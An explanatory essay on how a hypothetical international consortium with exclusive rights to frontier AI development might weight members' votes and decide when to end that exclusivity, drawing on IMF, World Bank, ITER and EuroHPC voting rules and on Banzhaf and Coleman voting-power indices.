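# Weighted voting and funders' vetoes over ending an international monopoly on frontier AI development

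## The decision to end exclusivity and the IMF voting model

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its day. In 2026, competing companies build it, most of them in the United States or China. Some writers on AI governance have proposed replacing that competition with a single international consortium, which would develop frontier AI for all the member states that own it. Each member would ban anyone else from developing frontier AI on its territory. Exclusivity is the rule that only the consortium may develop frontier AI. Opening is the lawful end of that rule, in whole or in part.

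A consortium with exclusive rights to develop frontier AI would need a way to decide when to end that exclusivity. Members would probably contribute very unequal amounts, and an obvious option is to give each member votes in proportion to its contribution of money, computing power or chips. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has worked roughly this way for eighty years. Under such a rule, one large funder may be able to block the end of exclusivity when every other member wants it, and under some versions it could end exclusivity against the wishes of the others. No such consortium exists as of October 2026, so evidence on how these voting rules work has to come from older institutions and from arithmetic.

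### Exclusive and non-exclusive proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out an early detailed version of the idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that would outperform people at most economically valuable work.) They described a single, heavily guarded facility that alone in the world could train models above a set limit on training computation. They suggested 10^24 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, as a suitable limit for the models of 2023. Member states would make cloud-computing providers refuse larger training runs and would verify one another's enforcement. They would also withhold AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules.

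Exclusivity of this kind consists of national prohibitions that a treaty requires its members to maintain. A vote to end exclusivity would release the members from that duty, but each would then have to change its own rules.

Hausenloy and colleagues say almost nothing about how MAGIC would be governed. Member states would support it collectively, but the proposal has no formula for dividing the contributions and no voting rule for any decision, including ending exclusivity. It also sets no end date or review date for exclusivity, and no procedure for ending it. This looks more like a choice of scope than an oversight, since they explicitly set aside political feasibility and legislative detail. The only change they foresee in the monopoly's reach is an expansion. As better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, they say MAGIC should lower the compute limit, which would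 bring more models under the monopoly. They also want MAGIC to stop building whenever it cannot prove a system safe, and to move on to more capable systems only once it can. The proposal doesn't say who would make either of those judgements.

The gap is an awkward one given the membership they have in mind. The United States and China might champion the project, every other nation would get an early and credible promise that it could join, and the benefits would go to all signatories equitably. That describes a body with a few very large contributors and a great many small ones. With one vote per member, the small contributors could decide the fate of something the large ones had mostly paid for. Votes by contribution would turn this round. (One published draft treaty, "Intelsat for AGI", also provides for an exclusive project.)

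Not every joint project would be exclusive. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a memo from November 2025, proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real strengths in AI but no frontier-scale developer of their own. Its 29 authors, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, against 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union. They argue that no bridge power could close that gap alone. Training a frontier model costs the same however many people later use it, so states that pool the cost can afford what none of them could afford alone. The partnership would add one more developer to compete with the American and Chinese ones. The memo is an expert proposal, not any government's official position. Because the partnership's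 whole purpose is to catch up with rivals, the plan assumes that those rivals will keep developing AI. Its members might well argue about whom to give access to their models, but they would have no monopoly to end.

### Why the date of opening matters to a funder

The case against ending exclusivity early is mostly about safety, and part of the risk comes from the consortium's own research. MAGIC would try to achieve today's level of capability with smaller opaque models, building the rest of the system from parts that people can understand and bound. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained these techniques could use them to make the largest existing models significantly more capable. They therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries. If the members lifted their prohibitions while such techniques were in circulation,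 outsiders would have better methods than before the consortium began, and permission to use them at full scale. They would still have those methods if a later vote restored the prohibitions.

The same paper concedes, however, that centralising research could be inefficient, and that a diversity of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress on AI safety. A member that gave this enough weight could vote on safety grounds to end exclusivity rather than delay.

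Each year of delay in ending exclusivity would also prolong the members' commercial and strategic lead. Hausenloy and colleagues expect controllable general-purpose systems to generate "enormous economic value", because they could automate a large fraction of the tasks people are now paid to do. While exclusivity lasts, that value reaches the world only through the members. The members would also have heavy costs to recover. Abecassis and colleagues give projections in which the cost of the leading training run rises from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They argue that high fixed costs and a low cost of serving each further user tend to produce markets in which the winner takes most, and that countries that control frontier AI will have little incentive to spread it. Other states must then either depend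 on foreign systems, whose owners can restrict or cut off service, or fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues were writing about the United States and China, but the members of an exclusive consortium would be in much the same position towards everyone else.

A large funder whose own companies would do best in an open market might want exclusivity to end as soon as it decently could. Under MAGIC's equitable sharing, it gives up the business those companies would have won and gets back a share like any other member's. Smaller members, who could never compete alone, might want exclusivity to last. So a voting rule has to cope with a dominant funder that pushes for opening as well as one that blocks it. A funder's vote would not show its motive, because one that votes to keep the monopoly can point to the danger of opening whether or not the danger is its reason.

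### How the IMF turns money into votes

The IMF lends to countries in financial crisis. It assigns each of its 191 members a quota, a financial share that broadly reflects the member's place in the world economy. According to the IMF's *Quota Reform* (2016), the quota formula weights gross domestic product at 50 percent, openness to the world economy at 30, economic variability at 15 and international reserves at 5. The quota determines the most a member must pay in, how much it can borrow and most of its votes.

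Every IMF member gets the same number of basic votes, whatever it pays in. The IMF fixes the sum of all basic votes at 5.502 percent of total votes. Each member also gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) of its quota. In 2016 the United States had a quota of about SDR 83 billion, which gave it about 830,000 votes. Tuvalu, the smallest member, had a quota of SDR 2.5 million, which gave it 25. Each also had somewhat more than 1,400 basic votes, calculated from the vote totals at the time. Basic votes therefore made up nearly all of Tuvalu's votes but less than 0.2 percent of the American total.

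A member's voting weight is its percentage of all votes. The United States has the largest, at 16.49 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). That weight has barely changed since the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) listed it as 16.53 percent.

The influence a member gets from a given voting weight depends on the required majority, which is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. The IMF uses three main majorities. The examples below of decisions that require 70 or 85 percent come from the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016).

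| Required majority | Examples of decisions | Weight that blocks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Approving a country's loan programme; cutting the rate of an SDR allocation already under way | 50 or more, if everyone votes |
| 70 percent | Setting the rates of charge on IMF credit; setting the interest rate on SDRs; suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30 |
| 85 percent | Changing IMF quotas; allocating SDRs; selling gold; amending the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty | More than 15 |

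How the IMF counts absent members would matter to anyone copying its rules. The 70 and 85 percent majorities are shares of total voting power, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. For ordinary decisions in the Board of Governors, where every member has a seat, the *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund* require only a majority of the votes cast, so absent members are not counted.

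The majority the IMF requires can depend on the direction of a change. SDRs are also a reserve asset that the IMF hands out to its members, normally in five-year periods. The IMF's Articles require an 85 percent majority to start such an allocation or to raise its rate midway, but only the ordinary majority to cut the rate. The drafters evidently wanted it to be harder to create more SDRs than to create fewer. A consortium treaty could likewise require different majorities for loosening the monopoly and for tightening it again.

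### When one member can block alone

A veto is one member's ability to stop a proposal alone. The rules, such as a treaty, may give a veto to a named member, or it may follow from the member's share of the votes and the required majority. Suppose a member holds *w* percent of all votes and a proposal needs *R* percent to pass. The other members together hold 100 − *w* percent. If that is less than *R*, they cannot pass the proposal without the member, so the member has a veto when *w* is greater than 100 − *R*.

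The United States holds 16.49 percent of the votes at the IMF, so it can block any decision that requires 85 percent. The other 190 members together hold 83.51 percent, which is 1.49 points too few even when they are unanimous. The United States can therefore stop a sale of the IMF's gold, which requires 85 percent, but cannot by itself stop a change in the interest rate on SDRs, which requires only 70 percent. Its veto comes from its quota and from the 85 percent rule, which has a history of its own, and no clause grants the United States a veto by name.

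The American veto also covers changes in quotas, which require 85 percent of the vote. The other members therefore cannot end the veto by cutting the American share of votes below 15 percent unless the United States agrees.

The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), uses a similar voting system. Members have one vote for each share they hold, and basic votes make up 5.55 percent of the total, according to the World Bank's *IBRD Percentage of Subscription by Country*. The World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* lists the United States with 15.98 percent of the votes as of April 2026, Japan with 6.88 percent and China with 5.75 percent. The United States holds 16.89 percent of the capital, so basic votes reduce its voting share by nearly a percentage point.

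The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* require most amendments to be accepted by three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 percent of total voting power. Members other than the United States hold 84.02 percent, less than one percentage point short. A few amendments, such as a change to the right to withdraw, need every member's acceptance. The IMF also requires three-fifths of its members to accept amendments to its Articles.

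That margin is less secure than the one at the IMF. Under the World Bank's *Articles of Agreement of the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD)*, raising the Bank's capital takes only three-fourths of the votes, so the United States cannot block an increase with its 15.98 percent. If the other members bought about 191,000 new shares and the United States bought none, its weight would fall to just under 15 percent and it would lose its veto over amendments. Japan alone already has more than 191,000 votes. The United States may therefore have to keep paying for new shares to preserve its veto through a capital increase. At the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, its weight is only 9.52 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*, which is far too little to block an 85 percent decision.

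If a consortium's treaty required 85 percent of the votes to end exclusivity, a funder with 16 percent could keep exclusivity in place indefinitely, even if every other member wanted to end it. That funder could end exclusivity on its own only if the treaty made exclusivity lapse whenever a vote to extend it failed.

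## Turning money and computing power into votes

A funder could end up with 16 percent of the votes or 40, depending on what the treaty counts as a contribution. Members that provide different resources will want different rules, and changing the rule can create or remove a veto even if every member gives the same amount as before.

### A consortium of five

A hypothetical consortium has five members. A supplies most of the computing power (compute) and less than a third of the money. B and D contribute a lot of money but have few or no chips. C and E each supply the same share of the money as of the compute.

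| Member | Percent of the money | Percent of the compute | Percent of the votes, with money weighted three to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column is a weighted average, so A's share is (3 × 30 + 70) ÷ 4 = 40 percent.

Suppose ending exclusivity takes two-thirds of the votes, so a member needs more than a third to block it alone. If only money counts, A has 30 percent and no veto, because the other four can pass a proposal with their 70 percent. If only compute counts, A has 70 percent and can pass or block any proposal alone. Under the blend, A's 40 percent gives it a veto, but to pass a proposal it needs almost 27 more points, which is more than any other member has.

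Adjusting the blend would not easily remove A's veto. If *m* is the weight on money, between 0 and 1, A holds 70 − 40*m* percent of the votes. That share stays above one-third until *m* reaches 11/12, so money would have to count eleven times as much as compute before A lost its veto. A could still block a decision if the ratio were two to one or five to one.

Fixed weights also give compute a quarter of the votes in the example, however little of it the members supply. If they supplied only a few hundred chips in total, whoever gave most of them would get many votes for little money. The alternative is to price the compute and add its value to the cash, but then the votes depend on the price. If the five members contribute $100 billion in cash and valuers put the compute at $33 billion, the votes match those in the table. If the valuers put the same compute at $100 billion, A's share rises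 from 40 to 50 percent.

### What a treaty could count

Cash is the simplest contribution to count, and an auditor can check it against the consortium's bank account. It favours members with large public budgets. The currency also matters. A country that joins the IMF pays up to 25 percent of its subscription in SDRs or in other members' currencies that the IMF specifies, and the rest in its own currency. A consortium that had to buy chips abroad would be unwise to take most of its budget in members' own currencies. Under a money-only rule, A could still earn votes with its chips by selling compute to the consortium at a high price and paying the proceeds back in as its contribution.

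The treaty could also give members votes for money they have promised but the consortium has not yet called for. This helps governments that want influence now but would rather pay later. The sums are easy to record, but a government can promise more than its parliament will approve. The IMF says that after its 2016 reform, shares changed only as members paid for the quota increases they had consented to. A consortium that counted promises could protect itself by taking votes away from members that missed a payment.

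Giving votes for computing power favours members that already have chips. The consortium could count the chips a member hands over or the hours of data-centre time it provides. Members could inflate either count by handing over old chips or offering time on machines that nobody wants to use.

Allocating votes by electricity would favor members with power to spare, who would have a real claim because power may become the scarcest input. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 systems and projected that the leading one would need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if trends continued. That equals the output of nine nuclear reactors and exceeds the demand of any existing industrial facility. Electricity use can be metered well enough, but basing votes on it would reward waste, since a site with inefficient chips draws more power for the same work.

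Some members might control an input that the chips depend on. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The quantities of such inputs can be measured. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers consume. The value of these inputs is harder to measure, because a sole supplier sets its own price and could gain votes by charging more. The treaty might also count the same inputs twice if another member bought them and gave the consortium the finished chips.

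Votes could also depend on how much each member's citizens and companies use the monopoly's AI, as measured by billing records. The satellite consortium Intelsat based votes on use of its satellites. A government could easily inflate its use of the AI, however, because software can generate any number of pointless queries.

### The IMF formula

The IMF avoids most of these problems by assigning each member a quota first, then using that quota to set how much the member must pay and most of its votes. Members therefore can't buy extra votes by volunteering extra money.

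The formula gives each member a calculated quota share:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the member's share of the world total, and the IMF rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent. GDP is a blend, 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at exchange rates that adjust for price differences. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives the other definitions. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments and receipts, variability is the standard deviation of its current receipts and net capital flows, and reserves are a twelve-month average. Even these measures can be inflated. Because openness adds payments to receipts, goods that merely pass through a country on their way elsewhere raise its figure.

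The exponent of 0.95 is the compression factor, which narrows the gap between large and small members. If one member's weighted average is 200 times another's, its calculated share is only about 153 times as large. The IMF has also simulated stronger and weaker compression, with exponents of 0.925 and 0.975. At 0.925, the larger member's calculated share would be about 134 times the smaller's.

Actual quotas differ from calculated ones because the formula only informs a negotiation. Calculated shares change every time the IMF updates its data. In the 2015 update, the combined calculated share of emerging and developing countries rose by 1.3 percentage points to 48.7 percent, according to the IMF. Actual quotas change only if an 85 percent majority approves and the members concerned consent and pay. Negotiators also pursue aims that the formula leaves out. For instance, the 2016 reform protected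 the shares of the poorest members, and IMF staff have worked on "dilution limits", which restrict how much of its share a member can lose.

A consortium could copy this and use an agreed formula, perhaps with a term for compute, to set each member's bill and voting weight. That would stop members from inflating their contributions, but they would then argue over the formula, and members that gained from an outdated distribution would have an incentive to delay a new one.

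### Shares, components and supercomputers

World Bank votes follow shareholdings, which reflect members' past purchases. Forethought quotes a complaint that ownership shares closely matched financial contributions when the Bank began, but that some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence out of proportion to their current costs. The same could happen in an AI consortium if the founders paid for the first data centre and later members paid for the ones that followed.

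ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, ties votes to contributions more directly. Its founding agreement, as reproduced by Law Insider, requires that the weights of members' votes "shall reflect their contributions to the ITER Organization". The agreement leaves the numbers to the ITER Council's rules of procedure, which the Council must adopt unanimously, according to Lexaris. Forethought gives the European Union 45.6 percent of the votes and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States 9.1 percent each. These figures need some caution because the author calls the work a rough note that draws heavily on conversations with language models, and the percentages add up to 100.2. Five-elevenths for the EU and one-eleventh for each of the others would nearly match the figures and add up to 100 percent.

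According to Forethought, ITER requires unanimity for its budget, changes in cost sharing, new members and amendments, so the EU's 45 percent gives it no special power over these decisions. On other questions, the members must first try to reach consensus. ITER's way of valuing contributions may be more useful to a consortium than its voting weights. A European Commission document lists papers for the project on value estimates, the form of each party's contribution, cost sharing and the allocation of procurement. If votes are based on values the members agreed on in advance, a member doesn't gain votes when its components run over budget.

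The rules of the EU's agency for ITER (Fusion for Energy, 2009) listed a fixed number of votes for each member, from one for Malta to five for France, 70 in all, so no measurement was needed. A member can't inflate its votes under this system, but the list has to be renegotiated whenever contributions change.

The closest existing arrangement to voting by computing power is EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and participating states that buys and runs supercomputers. A 2021 EU regulation gives the Union half of all votes. How the states divide the other half depends on the decision. They have equal votes on general administration, such as admitting members or appointing the director. When they choose where to put a new machine, the majority has to represent 55 percent of the EU member states and 65 percent of those states' population. The states' votes are weighted by their contributions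 to a machine only when the board approves tenders for it or decides whether to transfer, sell or decommission it.

For those decisions, the regulation counts the money that states have committed, and counts contributions in kind only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them beforehand. A proposal needs 75 percent of all votes, with absent members included in the total. The Union can therefore always block a proposal, and so can a state that provides more than half of the states' contributions, since it then holds more than 25 percent of all votes. The votes last until the partnership sells, transfers or decommissions the machine.

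An AI consortium could likewise distinguish between kinds of decision. Members that paid for a data centre have an obvious claim to decide what happens to it. They have a weaker claim to decide alone when to let everyone else develop frontier AI, because every member enforces the ban, including those that paid almost nothing.

The EU made its voting rules stricter when it extended the partnership to "AI gigafactories", facilities large enough to develop and run very large AI models. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), states vote on the public oversight of each gigafactory in proportion to their committed financial contributions, with no credit for contributions in kind. A state may lend the partnership computing time on its AI machines, but this time does not count as a contribution. Each public funder receives computing time in direct proportion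 to the money it put into the hardware.

This way, the EU doesn't have to value compute. The approach works for governments that need hardware they don't have. In the example, though, a money-only rule would cut A's share of the votes from 40 percent to 30 and remove its veto. A, which owns the chips the others need, might refuse to join, or join only if it could sell its compute at a good price.

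### Why compute is hard to count

Counting compute requires a unit. Epoch AI converts different chips into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, by comparing their specified peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, but warns that a chip's real usefulness depends on the work. Pilz and colleagues likewise added up manufacturers' advertised maximum performance. A treaty using either measure would give full credit for fast chips with slow connections between them, which are poor for training a large model. Tests on the consortium's own training jobs would be fairer, but members would have to agree on the tests, and chips that suit one kind of model may be worse for the next.

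Chips also lose value quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that H100s made up more than half of the computing performance in their dataset by July 2024. By January 2026, H100s brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). These figures compare installed machines with new sales, so plenty of H100s were still running, but few buyers were choosing them.

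Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. Suppose the consortium's compute grows at that rate, each member's share of the money stays the same, and A adds no chips. After one year, A's share of the compute falls from 70 percent to 28, and its share of the votes from 40 percent to 29.5. A therefore loses its veto, even though every machine it supplied still works. Counting chips at their purchase price would slow the decline only a little. The hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate A would have just under 32 percent of the votes after a year.

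The treaty would have to specify the day on which it counts members' computing power. A member about to fall below the blocking share would want an early vote, and its opponents would want to wait. A member could also bring in chips shortly before the count and remove them afterwards. One remedy is to count the computation each member's machines performed for the consortium over the previous year, which would give no credit for idle or obsolete chips. However, the managers who assign work to the machines would then influence how many votes each member has.

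It is also unclear when compute counts as a state's contribution. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An American data centre in another country might count as the contribution of the United States, the host country or the country whose companies rent it. A chip's location doesn't determine who uses it, and neither does its ownership, since most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026).

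If a government rents compute from a company and passes it on, the treaty should credit it for the rent but not also for the chips. If a company donates the compute, its home state gets votes for something the state didn't pay for. The EU's gigafactory rules avoid this by giving no votes for companies' spending. The Union pays up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, participating states at least match that, and a largely private consortium covers the rest. If the Union and the states together each pay 17 percent, the consortium pays 66 percent, but only the Union and the states vote on the partnership's board.

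### Who holds the compute

A's 70 percent of the compute is close to the real American share. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75 percent and China at 15 percent, which matches what Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. The Pilz dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, though Pilz and colleagues thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, relies on customs records instead of a list of known systems and gives nearly the same American share. It estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

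The Chinese share is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) takes its Chinese figures from Epoch AI's data and treats them as lower bounds because little information about Chinese computing is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty: Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. To claim votes for those chips, China would almost certainly have to admit having them.

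National totals also overstate what a state could bring to a consortium, since the leading frontier developers leave a great deal of the world's AI compute unused, according to Epoch AI. The totals still suggest how much a compute rule would favour the United States. If members' shares of the consortium's compute matched Epoch AI's national shares and votes depended only on compute, the United States could end exclusivity alone under a two-thirds rule. If money counted three times as much as compute, the United States would have a veto once it paid a little over 20 percent of the money, while China would have to pay more than 41 percent to get one.

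## Setting the required majority and working out who can block

Who can end exclusivity depends on the required majority as well as on how the votes are divided. Take the five members from the money-and-compute example, where A has 40 percent of the votes, B 20, C and D 15 each, and E 10, and suppose that ending exclusivity takes 90 percent. A, B, C and D each hold more than 10 percent, so any one of them can block the change. Together they hold exactly 90 percent, so E's vote can never change the result. If the treaty required 91 percent instead, E would have a veto too.

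Luxembourg was once in E's position. From 1958 to 1972, it had votes in the Council of the European Union but no influence on any outcome, because of how the other countries' votes added up (Petróczy 2026, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*).

Researchers therefore distinguish voting weight from voting power, which is a member's ability to change the result. The IMF and several development banks, however, use "voting power" to mean a member's share of the votes, so "total voting power" in their rules means all the votes.

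### Counting critical members

A coalition is any set of members who vote for a proposal. Each of the five members either supports the proposal or doesn't, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible coalitions, from nobody to all five. A coalition wins if its votes reach the required majority. A member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without that member's votes.

With a required majority of 67 percent, nine coalitions win:

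| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 75 | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 75 | A, B, D |
| A, B, E | 70 | A, B, E |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 90 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 85 | A, B |
| A, B, D, E | 85 | A, B |
| A, C, D, E | 80 | A, C, D |
| All five | 100 | A |

The coalition of A, B, C and E has 85 votes. B is critical because the coalition would have only 65 votes without it and would lose. C is not critical, since the coalition would still win with the 70 votes of the other three members.

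A is critical in all nine coalitions, as any member with a veto must be. B is critical in five, C and D in three each, and E in one, for a total of 21. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, is a member's share of that total. If *s* is the number of winning coalitions in which a member is critical, then:

Banzhaf index = *s* ÷ (the sum of *s* over all members)

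A's index is 9/21, or 43 percent, which is close to its 40 percent of the votes. B's index is 24 percent, a little more than its share of the votes. E has 10 percent of the votes but an index of less than 5 percent.

The index only compares members with one another, so it can't show whether the body as a whole is able to decide anything. A five-member body that required unanimity would hardly ever act, while one that let any member act alone would act almost all the time, yet each member's index would be one-fifth in both.

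The sociologist James Coleman proposed three measures in 1971 that tell such cases apart. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting rule*, argues that later writers wrongly treated them as a restatement of Banzhaf's index. With *n* members and *W* winning coalitions, they are:

| Measure | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | Share of all coalitions that win | *W* ÷ 2^*n* |
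| Power to prevent action | Share of winning coalitions that would lose without the member | *s* ÷ *W* |
| Power to initiate action | Share of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined | *s* ÷ (2^*n* − *W*) |

The same *s* appears in both of the last two formulas because each winning coalition that a member can break by leaving becomes a losing one that the member can complete by rejoining. At 67 percent, the consortium's power to act is 9/32. Member A can break all nine winning coalitions but can complete only nine of the 23 losing ones.

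### What a higher required majority does

The same count at 51 and 85 percent gives these results:

| | 51 percent | 67 percent | 85 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning coalitions, out of 32 | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| Power to act | 47% | 28% | 12.5% |
| Members with a veto | None | A | A and B |
| Banzhaf index of A | 13/23 (57%) | 9/21 (43%) | 4/14 (29%) |
| Banzhaf index of B | 3/23 (13%) | 5/21 (24%) | 4/14 (29%) |
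| Banzhaf index of C and of D | 3/23 (13%) | 3/21 (14%) | 2/14 (14%) |
| Banzhaf index of E | 1/23 (4%) | 1/21 (5%) | 2/14 (14%) |
| A's power to prevent | 13/15 (87%) | 9/9 (100%) | 4/4 (100%) |
| A's power to initiate | 13/17 (76%) | 9/23 (39%) | 4/28 (14%) |
| B's power to prevent | 3/15 (20%) | 5/9 (56%) | 4/4 (100%) |
| B's power to initiate | 3/17 (18%) | 5/23 (22%) | 4/28 (14%) |

At 51 percent nobody has a veto, because the other four can outvote A with their 60 percent. A gains a veto once the requirement passes 60 percent, and its power to prevent can't rise any further. Its power to initiate keeps falling, and so does its index, because at 85 percent B can block as well. C and D narrowly miss a veto at 85 percent, since each would need more than 15 percent of the votes.

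If exclusivity continues whenever a vote to end it fails, a funder in A's position that only wants to keep the monopoly already has the veto it needs at 61 percent. If the same funder wants opening, each further increase makes the vote harder to win. At 51 percent A needs only one of B, C or D, whereas at 85 percent it needs B and two of the other three. A funder negotiating the treaty might not know which outcome it will want ten years later, so it should be wary of asking for a very high requirement just because it guarantees a veto.

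John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations that created the IMF, argued in 1943 that the four-fifths majority the Americans wanted for major decisions would limit their power to obtain changes as much as it increased their power to stop them. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, quotes his warning that gold-producing countries might use the rule to stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. The Americans, who expected at the time to have 33 percent of the votes, got their special majorities despite his objections.

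### The IMF at different majorities

The IMF's 191 members can form about 3 × 10^57 coalitions, far too many to list. Petróczy used an algorithm that doesn't need to list them to calculate every member's Banzhaf index at each required majority from 50 to 87 percent. At 50 percent, the United States has 16.49 percent of the votes and 23.26 percent of the power. The other large members all have slightly less power than votes. Japan, for example, has 6.14 percent of the votes and 5.54 percent of the power.

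At 85 percent the American index falls to 2.90 percent, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's. Small members gain, with Iceland's index rising from 0.09 percent to 0.15 percent. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, had earlier calculated exact indices for the then 188 members and also found them rather sensitive to the required majority. The pattern seems to extend beyond the IMF. In a sample of organisations with weighted voting, Lemennicier (2015) found that power mostly rises in line with weight, but that the largest members can have far more or far less than their share, depending on the required majority.

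Petróczy then found that the members' power comes closest to their votes at a requirement of 58 percent if one squares the differences before adding them up, and 59 percent if one adds up their sizes. At 58 percent the American index is 16.93 percent, less than half a point from its voting weight. Fewer coalitions win at these higher requirements. Half of all coalitions win at a simple majority, compared with 26.16 percent at a requirement of 58 percent and 23.28 percent at 59 percent.

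A requirement of 58 percent also suits the five-member consortium quite well. A would have 44 percent of the power, B 20, and C, D and E 12 each, and nobody would have a veto. If the members want votes in proportion to contributions because they think influence should be too, they should probably choose a requirement near 58 percent for ordinary business. Opening may deserve a higher one. Leech accepts that a constitution can reasonably make some decisions difficult, to protect minorities or to make legislators think again, and a decision that might permanently release dangerous techniques could reasonably be one of them.

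Leech had done a similar calculation with the IMF's voting weights for 1999, when it had 178 governors and the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes. His Banzhaf figures are close to Petróczy's, at 25.40 percent for the United States under a simple majority and 3.57 percent at 85. He also worked out Coleman's measures:

| Required majority | Coalitions that win | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent |
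|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 16.7% |
| 60 percent | 21.9% | 98.3% | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| 70 percent | 3.2% | 99.99% | 3.3% | 79.4% |
| 85 percent | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% |

At 85 percent, about one coalition in 80,000 wins. Leech concluded that the IMF should drop its special majorities and that the United States should support this, since it would lose its formal veto but could still defeat 76 percent of winning coalitions by leaving them. He also calculated that for its power to match its 17.55 percent share of the votes, the United States would need 14.06 percent of the votes under a simple majority and 69.78 percent under the 85 percent rule.

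His advice to the United States depends on how much it values passing its own proposals compared with blocking others'. On a question such as opening, a funder might care almost entirely about blocking, in which case a guaranteed veto matters more than a high index.

The power to prevent is also easy to misread. With 17.55 percent of the votes, the United States could not block a 70 percent decision alone, yet its power to prevent at 70 percent was 99.99 percent. Japan had only 6.30 percent of the votes, but its power to prevent at 85 percent was 99.8 percent. These figures are so high because, when members vote at random, the few coalitions that reach a high requirement nearly all reach it by a small margin, so losing any large member takes them below it. If every other member wanted to end exclusivity, the margin would not be so narrow, and a lone opponent would need more than 15 percent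 of the votes to block an 85 percent decision, far more than Japan's share.

### Blocs, preferences and the choice of index

These measures treat every coalition as equally likely, though governments have allies and tend to vote with them. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected that indices which ignore preferences can't explain what a body like the Council of the European Union decides. Leech replied that the indices are meant for designing institutions, not for explaining their decisions. He said that giving each member an even chance of voting either way represents its right to do so and is "not a behavioural assumption".

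This seems right but incomplete. People who draft a treaty to last for decades can't know what each member will want, and they need some way to compare rules. It also means that "one coalition in 80,000" is not a forecast. The IMF has passed several decisions that needed 85 percent, because governments negotiate a proposal until enough of them can accept it. Leech says that the IMF very rarely takes formal votes, and that members bargain knowing how a vote would go.

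But some alignments are foreseeable, and they can completely change who has power. Suppose C, D and E always vote together, as a bloc with 40 percent. At 67 percent, A and the bloc can pass anything together but nothing without each other. Adding B's votes to either one's gives only 60 percent, so B has no power, although it had 24 percent of the power when everyone voted independently, with the same votes and under the same rule. At 51 percent, any two of the three would win, so A, B and the bloc would each have a third of the power, and A would have lost almost half of what it had without the bloc.

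Some researchers put such alignments into the index. Aleskerov, Kalyagin and Pogorelskiy (2008), in *Actual Voting Power of the IMF Members Based on Their Political-Economic Integration*, gave more weight to coalitions between countries in the same economic bloc or region. They applied this to the IMF's Executive Board, where most directors cast the combined votes of a group of countries, called a constituency. They calculated a country's power by multiplying its influence within its constituency by the constituency's influence on the board. According to Petróczy's summary, the constituency that included the Netherlands had more power than the United States when the required majority was 85 percent, which the classical indices would not predict. In a 2010 follow-up, the same researchers used trade between countries to estimate who would side with whom, and found that preferences mattered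 more as the required majority rose, especially for smaller countries.

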